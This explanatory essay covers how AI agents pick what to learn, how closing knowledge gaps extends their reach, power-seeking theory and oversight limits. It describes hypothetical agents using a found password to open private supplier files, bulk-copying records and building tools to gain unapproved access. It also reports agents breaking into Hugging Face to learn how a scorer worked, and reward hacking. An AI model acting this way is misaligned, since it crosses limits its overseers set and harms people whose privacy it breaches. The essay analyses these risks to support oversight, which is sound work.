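Suppose the agent has attempted three tasks many times. It has mastered rewording receipts and is improving at ledger moves. The third task is to guess whether the processor's next reference number will be odd. The processor generates these numbers at random, so practice cannot help.

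| Task | Success before | Success now | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a receipt | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Rehearse a ledger move | 40% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.12 bits | 20 points |
| Guess odd or even | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 bits | 0 points |

The prediction error here is the Brier score of a calibrated forecast. For a task with success rate *p*, that is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. An agent that practises whatever it predicts worst will therefore guess reference numbers, and it will keep doing so because it never gets better at it. Ledger moves have nearly as high a prediction error at first, but at a success rate of 90% it would be only 0.09, so getting better at this useful work would make guessing relatively more attractive to the agent.

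The information gain for ledger moves is based on the assumption that the agent considers two explanations of its failures equally likely. The next rehearsal has an 80% chance of success if the first explanation is right and a 40% chance if the second is. A success would raise the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 67%, and a failure would lower it to 25%. On average, the rehearsal would reduce the agent's uncertainty by 0.12 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The agent has only one explanation for each of the other tasks, so their information gain is zero.

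Information gain and learning progress favour the same task in this example, but they measure different things. A test that proved the database could never support a safe move would give the agent information without making it more competent. Conversely, practice can make an agent more reliable at a procedure it already understands. Information gain is therefore the more natural signal for knowledge gaps, and learning progress for capability gaps.

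Learning progress also has weaknesses. It is zero for tasks the agent has never tried or has always failed. It would also miss the yen error, because the agent's own test always passes, so pricing looks mastered. Learning progress is also sensitive to luck. If the agent compares two groups of ten guesses at reference numbers, their success rates will differ by about 18 points on average, nearly as much as the real improvement in ledger moves. With 1,000 guesses in each group, the average difference falls to about 2 points. *SEAR* (2026), a robotics paper, cites a finding that lucky draws account for a substantial fraction of the apparent self-improvement of language-model agents.

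### MAGELLAN

An agent with thousands of possible goals cannot attempt each one often enough to measure its progress. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to predict its progress instead, including on goals it has never practised. Ideally, the agent would choose a goal by how much further practice would raise its success rate. It can't observe that in advance, so MAGELLAN uses recent progress as an estimate.

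1. A copy of the agent's language model reads a description of a goal and the starting situation. A small network turns the resulting activations into an estimated probability of success.
2. After each attempt at a goal, the agent records whether it succeeded. It regularly retrains this competence estimator on its most recent attempts.
3. It also keeps older versions of the estimator. Its learning progress on goal *g* is |*C*now(*g*) − *C*then(*g*)|, the absolute difference between the current estimate and an older one. Taking the absolute value means that forgetting also counts, so the agent returns to skills it is losing.
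4. It chooses goals with probability proportional to this progress. If two goals show progress of 20 and 10 points and the rest show none, it picks them two thirds and one third of the time. It also makes some choices completely at random. All its choices are random at first, and the share falls to 20%.
5. It attempts the chosen goal, learns from the result by trial and error, and repeats the process.

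The estimator can predict progress on goals the agent has not practised because training it on one goal also changes its estimates for goals with similar internal representations. If the payment agent got better at refunds in euros, for example, the estimator might also predict progress on refunds in pounds.

Gaven and colleagues tested this on Flan-T5, an older model with only 248 million parameters, in a text game called Little-Zoo. The agent moves around, picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, though not always obviously. For instance, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to obtain plants. Another 16% of goals involved picking something up, and only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore.

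One alternative is to regularly pause training and test the agent on every goal. This captures how practice on one goal affects others, but even one test per goal every 1,000 episodes would require 25 test episodes for each training episode. MAGELLAN estimated competence about as accurately without additional tests. A less demanding alternative is to keep a separate record of the agent's results on each goal, but this provides no information about a goal until the agent tries it. On new goals, this method's estimates were off by 0.53 on average, compared with 0.11 for MAGELLAN.

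Over 500,000 training episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Of the two methods it beat, one kept separate records for each goal and the other chose goals at random. A version that tracked progress for groups of goals defined by experts learned faster. The experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, and when this version chose at random, it picked a group first. With five groups, a fifth of its random choices would be carnivore goals, compared with one in 1,000 of MAGELLAN's.

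Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. When the agent was already making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN generalised from the old carnivore goals to the new ones and did as well as the version with expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and the version with expert groups again found learnable goals sooner.

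These results support predicting learning progress instead of measuring it goal by goal, but they don't show that learning progress is the best signal. Gaven and colleagues did not compare it with prediction error or information gain in these experiments, and Little-Zoo has no random events that could trap an agent. Gaven and colleagues also advise against generalising the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

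### Agents whose only goal is information

Some theorists have studied agents whose only goal is information. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed one that needs no teacher or rewards and tries to explore its world as well as possible. It works only in deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that in other worlds the agent may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever.

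Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this. Their agent starts with a list of environments it might be in and gives each a probability *w*. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule to *w*′. The information gain is

Ent(*w*) − Ent(*w*′),

where Ent(*w*) = −Σ *w* log₂ *w* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the probabilities. Before the observation, the expected gain is

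Ent(*o*) − Σ *w*(*ν*) · Ent(*o* | *ν*),

where *o* is the next observation and *ν* runs over the possible environments. Ent(*o*) measures how uncertain the agent is about what it will see. The sum measures how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew which environment it was in.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents that learn in unknown environments, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent maximises only Ent(*o*), while an information-seeking agent maximises the whole expression, which is the expected information gain. For ledger moves, Ent(*o*) is 0.97 bits and the expected gain is 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12 bits. For reference numbers, Ent(*o*) is 1 bit and the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The entropy-seeking agent therefore guesses reference numbers, while the information-seeking agent rehearses ledger moves.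 In a deterministic world, an agent that knew its environment could predict every observation, so the subtracted sum would be zero and both agents would maximise the same quantity.

The expected gain is never negative, but a particular observation can leave the agent less certain. If the agent is 97% sure of a rule and then finds evidence that lowers its confidence to 50%, its uncertainty rises from 0.19 bits to 1 bit. The agent can still choose observations that might have this result, because it chooses them by their expected gain.

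According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of their actions, measured by their own goal, approaches the best possible value over time. Orseau and colleagues also prove that their information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, even in a world with chance events. An ordinary reward-seeking agent may learn only the value of what it already does, like the tribe that performed a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. An information-seeking agent would skip the ritual if it gave any probability to the sun rising anyway and expected to learn more from skipping it than from any other action.

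It would eventually deal with the yen error for the same reason. If the payment agent gave its pricing rule a 99.9% chance of being right, checking one yen charge would yield at most about 0.01 bits of information. The agent would still run the check once no larger gains were left. By contrast, an agent that weighs the value of an answer against the cost of getting it might never run the check.

This guarantee holds only if the true environment is on the agent's list. In theory, the list can contain every environment a computer could simulate, but a real agent can consider far fewer. The guarantee therefore does not cover an agent that has no concept of a held charge.

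Information as a sole goal also leaves out the harm that an experiment does. Such an agent would be just as willing to test duplicate charges on real customers as on the test system if it expected to learn the same amount. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids inescapable traps, but the protection comes from its interest in learning more. It would not necessarily avoid destroying the ledger if it could go on learning afterwards. (A goal of this kind can also give an agent reason to seek resources.)

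One compromise is to seek information only when there is plenty to gain. BayesExp, described in the 2016 thesis, explores when the expected information gain is above a threshold and otherwise pursues reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so BayesExp eventually explores small uncertainties too. Its performance approaches the best possible in the long run, but this doesn't limit the harm it could do while exploring.

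### Who should plan the learning

Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents should increasingly plan and evaluate their own learning. They divide this work into knowing the agent's abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the plan worked.

They give two reasons why arrangements that people fix in advance stop working. The agent may move to a new kind of work that the old method doesn't suit. For example, practice that relies on checking code against tests would not help the payment agent write better apologies to customers. The agent may also outgrow its training. They cite the example of a model that improves faster at solving problems than at checking its solutions, so its own checks can no longer guide it.

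Liu and van der Schaar's best example of self-directed learning is Voyager, a 2023 agent that chose its own tasks in Minecraft and saved new skills as short programs. It outperformed versions that followed externally designed plans, including a curriculum written by experts. However, people had fixed its learning method, which it never reconsidered. Progress was also easy to measure by counting the skills it acquired and the items it made. The comparison supports letting an agent choose its own exercises, but provides little evidence on whether to let it decide what counts as progress. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary and ask for systematic studies.

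They want people and agents to share the work. An agent in full control of its learning could get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift away from what people want, while people who control every step will eventually slow it down. They suggest three ways to share the work.

- People and agents each take the parts they do best.
- People set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them.
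- People start with most of the control and hand it over as the agent proves capable and trustworthy.

People should probably let agents choose their own exercises before letting them test their own progress. If an agent picks a poor exercise, an independent test will show that it has not improved, but if the agent also writes and marks the test, the failure may go unnoticed. This is a practical concern because current agents are overconfident. Liu and van der Schaar also want agents to learn by exploration only in sealed test environments until people can monitor them continuously and intervene.

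### Do self-chosen exercises match real needs?

Many recent systems use self-play, in which a model sets its own tasks, attempts them and learns from the results. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Absolute Zero system as generating the tasks that maximise its own learning progress. Other systems use difficulty as a substitute that takes less compute to measure. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero rewards one model for writing mathematical questions that leave another uncertain, and penalises repetition. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) favours valid tasks at the edge of what the solving model can learn.

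A system can measure difficulty from a few attempts, without comparing results before and after practice. But difficulty, like prediction error, doesn't show whether practice will help. A task with a 50% success rate may be one the model is about to master, or it may be as pointless to practise as guessing reference numbers. *Learning What to Practice* presents DiagEvo, a system that instead stores the recurring causes of past mistakes and writes new questions about them. This is more like closing known gaps, though it can only work on detected mistakes.

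*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, says a training task must be valid, the model must be able to learn from it, and it must exercise abilities the model will need later. Difficulty and learning progress concern only whether the model can learn from a task. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, tested what happens when a system neglects later needs. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, take turns breaking correct programs and repairing them. The model earned a reward for creating bugs that it could fix in only some attempts.

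The bugs became harder and the repairs improved, as intended. But when Choi and colleagues tested the model on more realistic bugs, its success rate rose early and later fell, especially on human-made bugs. A program can fail its tests in many ways that no programmer would produce, and the reward did not favour realistic mistakes. Choi and colleagues then "anchored" the training to 900 reference bugs by mixing them into the repair exercises and giving the model an additional reward for creating bugs that resembled them. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired on 127 programming tasks, each with a bug from every source.

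| Source of the bug | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to plant a bug | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Faulty model code edited by people | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The original model averaged 25.8%, so ordinary self-play still helped overall. Choi and colleagues used a separate set of realistic bugs to choose which stage of training to test, and this may have hidden some of the later decline. Anchoring raised the average by 7 points, but most of the gain was on bugs that language models had made. On bugs planted by people, the difference was 1.3 points, or fewer than two programs.

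When all the reference bugs came from people, the model repaired 67.5% of the bugs that people had planted, the best result for that source, but its overall average fell to 34.4%. Whoever supplies the reference bugs therefore has considerable influence over which gaps the model closes. As few as 50 reference bugs helped. The test still favours anchoring somewhat, because the reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs. People also planted their bugs on request, so even these may differ from the problems that users report.

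Self-play also tends to neglect work that is hard to score automatically. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that, on short questions with checkable answers, a search agent trained on its own questions matched or beat agents trained with human-written questions and answers. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) criticises existing methods for keeping to such tasks when many real requests have no clear boundaries. It proposes adding a judge model to the loop, which widens the range of exercises but makes the results depend on the judge. The payment agent could easily spend its week on code with automatic tests and never practise explaining a disputed charge to a customer.

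The agent could combine its own estimates of learning progress with the number of jobs of each kind and the cost of a failure, which it has to get from the company. Suppose a week of practice would raise the success rate by 20 points for ledger moves and by 5 points for changes to the refund code. Based on learning progress alone, the agent would practise ledger moves. But if the company needs one ledger move and 200 refund changes a year, practising ledger moves would prevent 0.2 failures a year, while practising refund changes would prevent 10. Ledger moves should still come first if a failed move costs more than 50 times as much as a failed refund change.

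## How closing a gap extends an agent's reach

An agent that has decided which gap to work on still needs the means to close it. To practise ledger moves, for example, the payment agent needs a copy of the ledger, permission to change that copy and enough computing time. These are part of its reach, which means the systems, data, permissions and people that it can affect or draw on. An agent can close some gaps with the reach it already has, but it has to extend its reach to close others, and it may keep the added reach after the task ends.

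### Routes and what they require

An agent can ask someone, look something up, run an experiment, build or obtain a tool, or retrain.

| Route | Example from the payment service | Reach required | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Ask an engineer which refunds need approval | A channel to a person and some of that person's time | The answer, in the agent's memory |
| Look up | Search last year's records for yen payments | Read access to the records | Copies of whatever the agent read |
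| Experiment | Send one charge twice to the processor's test system | Permission to act on a system | Any changes the experiment made |
| Build or obtain a tool | Write a program that checks every ledger entry after a move | The ability to run code, and any access the program uses | The program, ready for other tasks |
| Retrain | Adjust the model's weights after practice | Training data, computing power and permission to alter the model | A changed model in every later task |

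An agent can often reach the same answer by several routes. To settle the retry question, the payment agent could read the processor's public documentation, write to its support staff, or send a duplicate charge to either the test system or a real customer's card. The answer is worth the same in each case, so the agent should choose a route by its reliability and the burden it imposes. If the test system takes a day to set up and the agent counts only its own time, it may well prefer the customer's card.

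Retraining can make an agent more powerful without giving it any new permissions. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes EvoSyn, a system that measures where an agent fails and writes more practice tasks of that kind for the next round of training. On one benchmark, after the first round the agent was weakest at tasks with many write operations, which change data instead of only reading it. The next round contained more of these tasks, and the agent got better at them. An overseer who had allowed the agent to change data when it was bad at it might want to reconsider that permission after the retraining.

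### Agents that make their own tools

Many recent agents write a new tool when none of their existing ones suits the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical loop. Suppose the payment agent has to compare the ledger with a bank statement in a format that none of its tools can read.

1. The agent searches its library for a suitable skill, which is a stored procedure or program, and finds only poor matches.
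2. Its language model drafts a new skill.
3. The agent runs the draft in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real systems, and checks the output on a few test cases.
4. If the draft passes, the agent stores it in the library and uses it. If it fails, the agent hands the task to a person.

In this loop, a person gets involved only when the agent fails to make the tool. The test cases check whether the output is correct, but not whether the agent should have the access the tool uses. The payment agent's program could pass its test on a sample statement, then fetch real statements from the finance department's server with a password the agent found in an old script.

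Systems differ in what prompts them to make a tool or skill. *MetaForge* (2026) describes an agent that checks during a task whether its existing tools are adequate. If they are not, it writes a new one, tests it and adds it to its collection. Other systems start from failures. *EvoSkill* (2026) instructs a model to compare a wrong answer with the correct one, work out what capability would have prevented the error, and consider editing an existing skill before creating another. *SkillMentor* (2026) has a model find the most important mistake in a failed run and write a skill that teaches the agent to avoid it.

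Some agents also make tools that no current task requires. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes this to open-ended curiosity and cites FRIDAY and STELLA, which set their own exercises or look for specialised resources. If an agent makes tools only for assigned tasks, its overseers can roughly predict from those tasks what it will be able to do. This is much harder to predict if the agent also makes tools out of curiosity.

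An agent can extend its reach permanently by keeping a new tool. Some systems, such as CREATOR, make tools for one occasion and do not keep them (*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse*, 2026). The system in *CacheRouter* (2026) stores each new skill and registers it automatically, so that the agent can find it in later tasks. Alita writes Python programs from scratch when its existing tools are insufficient (*Mem$^2$Evolve*, 2026). A related system, Alita-G, keeps the tools that succeed, but it depends on knowing the correct answers (*Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, 2026). An agent at work rarely has those answers, so it may keep a tool that only seems to succeed.

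Tools that agents build themselves can also be faulty. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could build tools from a general description of what was needed. Even state-of-the-art models struggled to produce precise interfaces or working code in a single attempt. Repeated testing and repair, as in the loop above, should catch some of these faults, but only those the test cases reveal.

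A tool can extend an agent's reach using only permissions the agent already has. At one record a minute, the payment agent would need 138 days to read its 199,000 unread records, but a simple program might copy them all in an hour. An overseer who granted read access for occasional lookups may not have meant to allow bulk copying. An agent can also combine tools. With one program that reads suppliers' emails and another that posts to a public website, it could publish the emails. Ten tools make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so an overseer who approves tools one at a time soon leaves most combinations unexamined.

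### From useful knowledge to access nobody granted

An agent can come to seek access that its overseers did not intend it to have, even if it has no interest in power for its own sake. The argument for this has four steps.

1. Knowledge and capability help with most goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that agents with many different goals would value many kinds of information as a means to those goals.
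2. An agent that ranks gaps by value per dollar, but leaves out permissions and other people's costs, will treat access as cheaper than it is. A password that it happens to find costs it almost nothing to use.
3. The agent closes permitted gaps first, because they are easier or because it respects its limits. The gaps that remain therefore increasingly lie behind a boundary.
4. A target such as "complete coverage" gives the agent no reason to stop at that boundary.

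Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests something like a human urge. He compares the tendencies to filing a tax return, which people do to stay out of trouble. An agent could likewise seek access only because its plan requires it.

Suppose a company tells an agent to add the missing address to every record in a database of 10,000 suppliers. The agent can find 9,700 of the addresses in public registers and in files it has permission to read. The other 300 suppliers are people who work from home and have asked the company to keep their addresses private. Only the legal department has permission to open the files that contain those addresses.

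| Records completed | Records left | Private share of those left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 9,400 | 600 | 50% |
| 9,600 | 400 | 75% |
| 9,700 | 300 | 100% |

If the private share of all records is *q* and the agent has completed a share *x* without opening any private file, then the private share of what remains is *q*/(1 − *x*). The boundary hardly matters at first, but after 9,700 records the agent cannot progress further without the private addresses, even though its goal and methods have not changed. An overseer who watched only the first day's work would learn little about how the agent behaves at the boundary.

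The agent's next step depends partly on how the company values the result. Suppose a complete database of 10,000 records is worth $1,000. If the company pays in proportion to the records collected, the last 300 are worth $30. If it pays only for a complete database, they are worth the full $1,000, because the other 9,700 earn nothing without them. The agent could write to the suppliers for consent, which would cost $60, or open the files with a password it has found, which would cost $1.

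| Next step | Gain with partial credit | Gain if only a complete database counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and explain why | $0 | $0 |
| Ask the suppliers, if all agree | −$30 | $940 |
| Use the password | $29 | $999 |
| Use the password, counting $5 of harm per supplier | −$1,471 | −$501 |

If the agent counts only its own costs, using the password comes out best under both schemes. Counting $5 of harm for each supplier reverses this, but $3 would not be enough if only a complete database counts, since the agent would still gain $99. An agent that merely puts a price on other people's privacy will therefore violate it whenever the target is valuable enough. (Whether to treat a permission as a price or as a fixed limit is a choice for the agent's designers.)

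The agent might also work out many of these suppliers' home addresses from delivery notes and old invoices that it has permission to read. It would then complete the records without breaking any access rule, even though the suppliers had asked for privacy and nobody at the company had agreed to override that request.

Completing the last record might not end the work either. If each of the 10,000 records independently has a 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent told to make the whole database correct would have good reason to keep checking, and new gaps would appear whenever a supplier moved.

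### Finite tasks

The most practical objection is that ordinary tasks end. Information has finite value in a finite task, so an agent should stop looking once finding the remaining answers would take more effort than they are worth. Bostrom accepts much of this, noting, for example, that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Enhancing its own abilities or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

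A finite value can still exceed a cost that the agent has underestimated. In the supplier example, the last 300 addresses are worth only $30 with partial credit, but that is far more than the $1 the agent thinks it costs to use the password.

A limited goal also doesn't guarantee a limited search. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that it had counted correctly, then check again, and keep acquiring resources for further checks. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for its effort.

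This conclusion depends on checks being free. Suppose a job is worth $1,000, the agent estimates a 10% chance that it has made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. The first check is worth 5% of $1,000, or $50, and each later check is worth half as much as the one before, so the sixth is worth $1.56 and the seventh $0.78. If each check costs $1, the agent stops after six, but if checks are free it never stops. Real agents pay for their computing time, so endless checking is less likely than Bostrom's example suggests. The danger is greater where the work falls on someone else, as when the agent emails the same suppliers every week to confirm their addresses.

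### What the power-seeking theorems cover

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that agents would seek power under many different goals. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

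Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward an optimal policy could collect from that state onward, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two places to stay permanently, the state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

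The main result uses symmetry. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it choose between two.

1. Take any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice.
2. Swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of the other final states. The new reward function makes keeping running the best choice.
3. Every reward function that favours shutting down therefore has a counterpart that favours keeping running, so reward functions of the second kind are at least as common.

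If an agent can reach two final states by staying on, and rewards are independent and random, shutting down is best only a third of the time. If staying on led to nine final states, shutting down would be best a tenth of the time.

The theorem is about optimal policies, but trained agents fall well short of optimal. It also applies only to models with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that designers usually try to choose a good reward function instead of an arbitrary one. They expect the main conclusions to extend to trained agents but have not proved this.

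A more important limitation for gap-closing is that the agent in this model always sees exactly which state it is in, and its optimal policy already takes into account what every action will do. The agent has nothing to learn, so information has no value to it. The theorem may therefore suggest why an agent would hold on to tools and permissions, but it cannot show that an agent would seek knowledge. Good's theorem about free evidence is more relevant to that claim, although it also assumes an ideal agent.

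A trained agent could still learn to extend its reach without being optimal. If using a password it found sometimes raised its score during training, the agent would become more likely to do it again. But an agent that was never rewarded for this might not develop the tendency, even if an optimal policy would use the password. The behaviour that training rewarded is therefore a better guide to what a trained agent will do than the theorem is.

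### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He therefore studies what an ideally rational agent, Sia, would choose if her desires were random.

He finds that in a single choice between two actions, Sia's desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When there are several choices in sequence, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that keep more choices open and, in many cases, that preserve her present desires. For example, suppose she can take one of ten prizes, and a new one becomes available each day. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she takes the first only if she prefers it to all nine others. The chance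 of that is one in ten, so she will probably wait.

Gallow finds that Sia has no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving her own mind. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because she cannot predict what she would choose afterwards. A bias towards keeping choices open is also different from seeking power or safety. If surviving a round of Russian roulette gave her another set of choices while declining to play ended the game, the bias would favour playing.

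These results make the first step of the argument a weaker prediction about agents whose goals are unknown. They matter less for the supplier agent, because the company gave it the goal of closing gaps, and for knowledge-seeking agents, because their only goal is information. Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing also makes the second step more important. Whether it is rational for the supplier agent to use the password depends on which drawbacks and risks it takes into account, including the risk of being discovered.

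Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom's and Gallow's. He treats information as one way of increasing an agent's power and thinks that most goals give an agent some reason to seek power. But he proves that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, an agent choosing between access to a database and an email account would find the database more useful for completing supplier records, but the email account more useful for negotiating prices. Tarsney expects the idea that agents seek power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent filling in supplier records has no such chance, so predictions about it have to rely on its particular goal.

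*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the question of what it means for an action to promote a goal. One answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved. By that definition, opening a private file clearly promotes the goal of completing a database, but it is harder to say what would promote a vaguer goal, such as getting better at one's job.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He mainly argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Opening 300 private files is far less extreme than that,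 so the supplier example could be realistic even if Thorstad is right.

His point about several goals also applies to the supplier agent. With partial credit, the agent gains about 10 cents for each private file it opens, so even a slight concern for privacy would stop it. If only a complete database counts, it gains $3.33 a file, and only a much stronger concern would stop it. Training can give an agent such a concern, but overseers would need to test whether the concern is strong enough to outweigh the target.

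Thorstad supports his view with an informal test in which he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise an unacceptable method when someone pointed it out. The test is weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task when nobody asks, especially as agents in other experiments often recognised a problem and carried on.

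### The breach of Hugging Face

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research judged that OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

This partly fits the argument above. The agents lacked information that would help them achieve their goal, and they extended their reach to get it. Many also had impossible tasks, so, like the supplier agent after its 9,700th record, they had no permitted way to succeed.

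A rival explanation is that training had rewarded the agents for passing tests by any means. On this view, they sought information about the scorer to get a passing score, not to close gaps in general. The kind of information they sought supports this explanation, because details of how a task will be marked are less useful to an agent trying to understand the task. But Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the agents' training incidents, so their findings cannot establish what training had rewarded.

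The two explanations are compatible. Training could have given the agents the goal of passing, and they could have looked for information because it is useful for almost any goal. The explanations do lead to different predictions, however. An agent that cares only about its score should stop searching once it has passed, and should ignore private information that cannot affect the result. An agent that tries to close gaps for their own sake might keep searching after it has passed and seek out that private information too. Researchers could test this by giving agents solvable tasks and placing information behind a boundary, some of it useful for the score and some of it only missing from the agent's records.

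The breach cannot replace such a test, because passing and learning about the scorer went together. The agents were also being tested on hacking, so breaking into systems was closer to their assigned work than it would be for an agent that fills in supplier records. One incident involving a single developer's agents is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Training could also turn information-gathering from a means into a goal. Thorstad describes an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In environments with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An agent rewarded in training for filling gaps might similarly keep gathering information that nobody needed. Thorstad replies that such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, and that many examples come from very simple systems.

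Rewarding an agent for closing gaps could also have the opposite effect. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low learned to put a bucket over its head so it could not see any. If a company scored the payment agent on how few known gaps remained open, the agent could improve its score by not looking for new ones, and the yen error would go undetected.

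## Limits that keep gap-closing within what overseers intend

The company that wanted complete supplier records also wanted to keep 300 home addresses private, but its agent's target included only the first aim. Designers could let people choose which gaps to fill, give the agent a goal it can finish sooner, or make it cautious or unsure enough to ask. Each limit depends on assumptions about the agent or its overseers that could be wrong.

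### Reporting a gap without authority to close it

An agent needs far fewer permissions to report that a record is incomplete than to complete it. Designers can therefore let an agent look for gaps in any data it may already read, and have people rank the gaps and decide which ones it may close and how. The supplier agent would report that 300 records lack an address, that writing to the suppliers would cost $60, and that the legal department's files contain the addresses. An employee who knows why those files are private could choose to send the letters or leave the records incomplete, so the decision would no longer depend on the agent's own estimate of what privacy is worth. This arrangement is stricter than Liu and van der Schaar's suggestion that an agent manage its own learning within limits that people set.

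The agent's permissions have to enforce the separation, because instructions alone may not. If the agent has a working password and is told not to use it, the company is still relying on the agent to comply.

The most obvious drawback is delay. If the payment agent reports 40 gaps a week and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each, the review takes ten hours. The service may keep billing customers twice until the engineer reaches the question about retries. If the answers to 30 of the 40 are in public documentation, the company could let the agent look those up without asking, which would cut the review to two and a half hours. But a blanket exemption for lookups would let the supplier agent infer private addresses from old invoices.

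Overseers also have blind spots, and may rank a question about an unfamiliar payment status last. The agent could argue for the question in its report, but the more its arguments influence the ranking, the less independent the ranking is of the agent.

The list also depends on the agent's account of its gaps. "Complete supplier records" and "open 300 private files" can describe the same job, and a busy reviewer might approve one and refuse the other. The yen error would not appear on the list, because the agent doesn't know about it. Overseers can look for such omissions by checking the agent's work against something it did not produce. A random sample of 300 of last year's records would have only about a 26% chance of including a yen payment. Comparing the new code with one past payment in each currency would expose the error in at most 40 comparisons, but someone has to think of sorting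 the payments by currency.

### Goals that end

Overseers can remove some of the agent's reasons to cross a boundary by asking for less. If the scope is "add every address that appears in a public register or a file you may read", the job is complete at 9,700 records and the other 300 no longer count as gaps. The scope also has to cover what the agent may do with its sources, or it would permit the inference from old invoices.

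A budget limits how much an agent does but not what kinds of action it takes. With $50, the supplier agent could afford to use the password ($1) but not to write the letters ($60), so a tight budget could push it towards the route its overseers least want.

A threshold for "good enough" gives the agent a point at which to stop. If 97% of the records are enough, it can stop at 9,700. If the company asks for 98%, the agent needs 100 of the private addresses, and the company may not know beforehand that only 97% is possible without them. The threshold should also apply to certainty. An agent told to be as sure as possible can keep checking its work, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, while one told to be 95% sure can stop, though it will stop too soon if it is overconfident. A threshold still doesn't distinguish between ways of reaching it, because addresses from private files count towards the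 98% as much as addresses from letters.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, limits how hard an agent searches for the best action. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes the problem it addresses. A program that maximises its stock market winnings may cause a crash if its goal leaves out everything else its operators care about.

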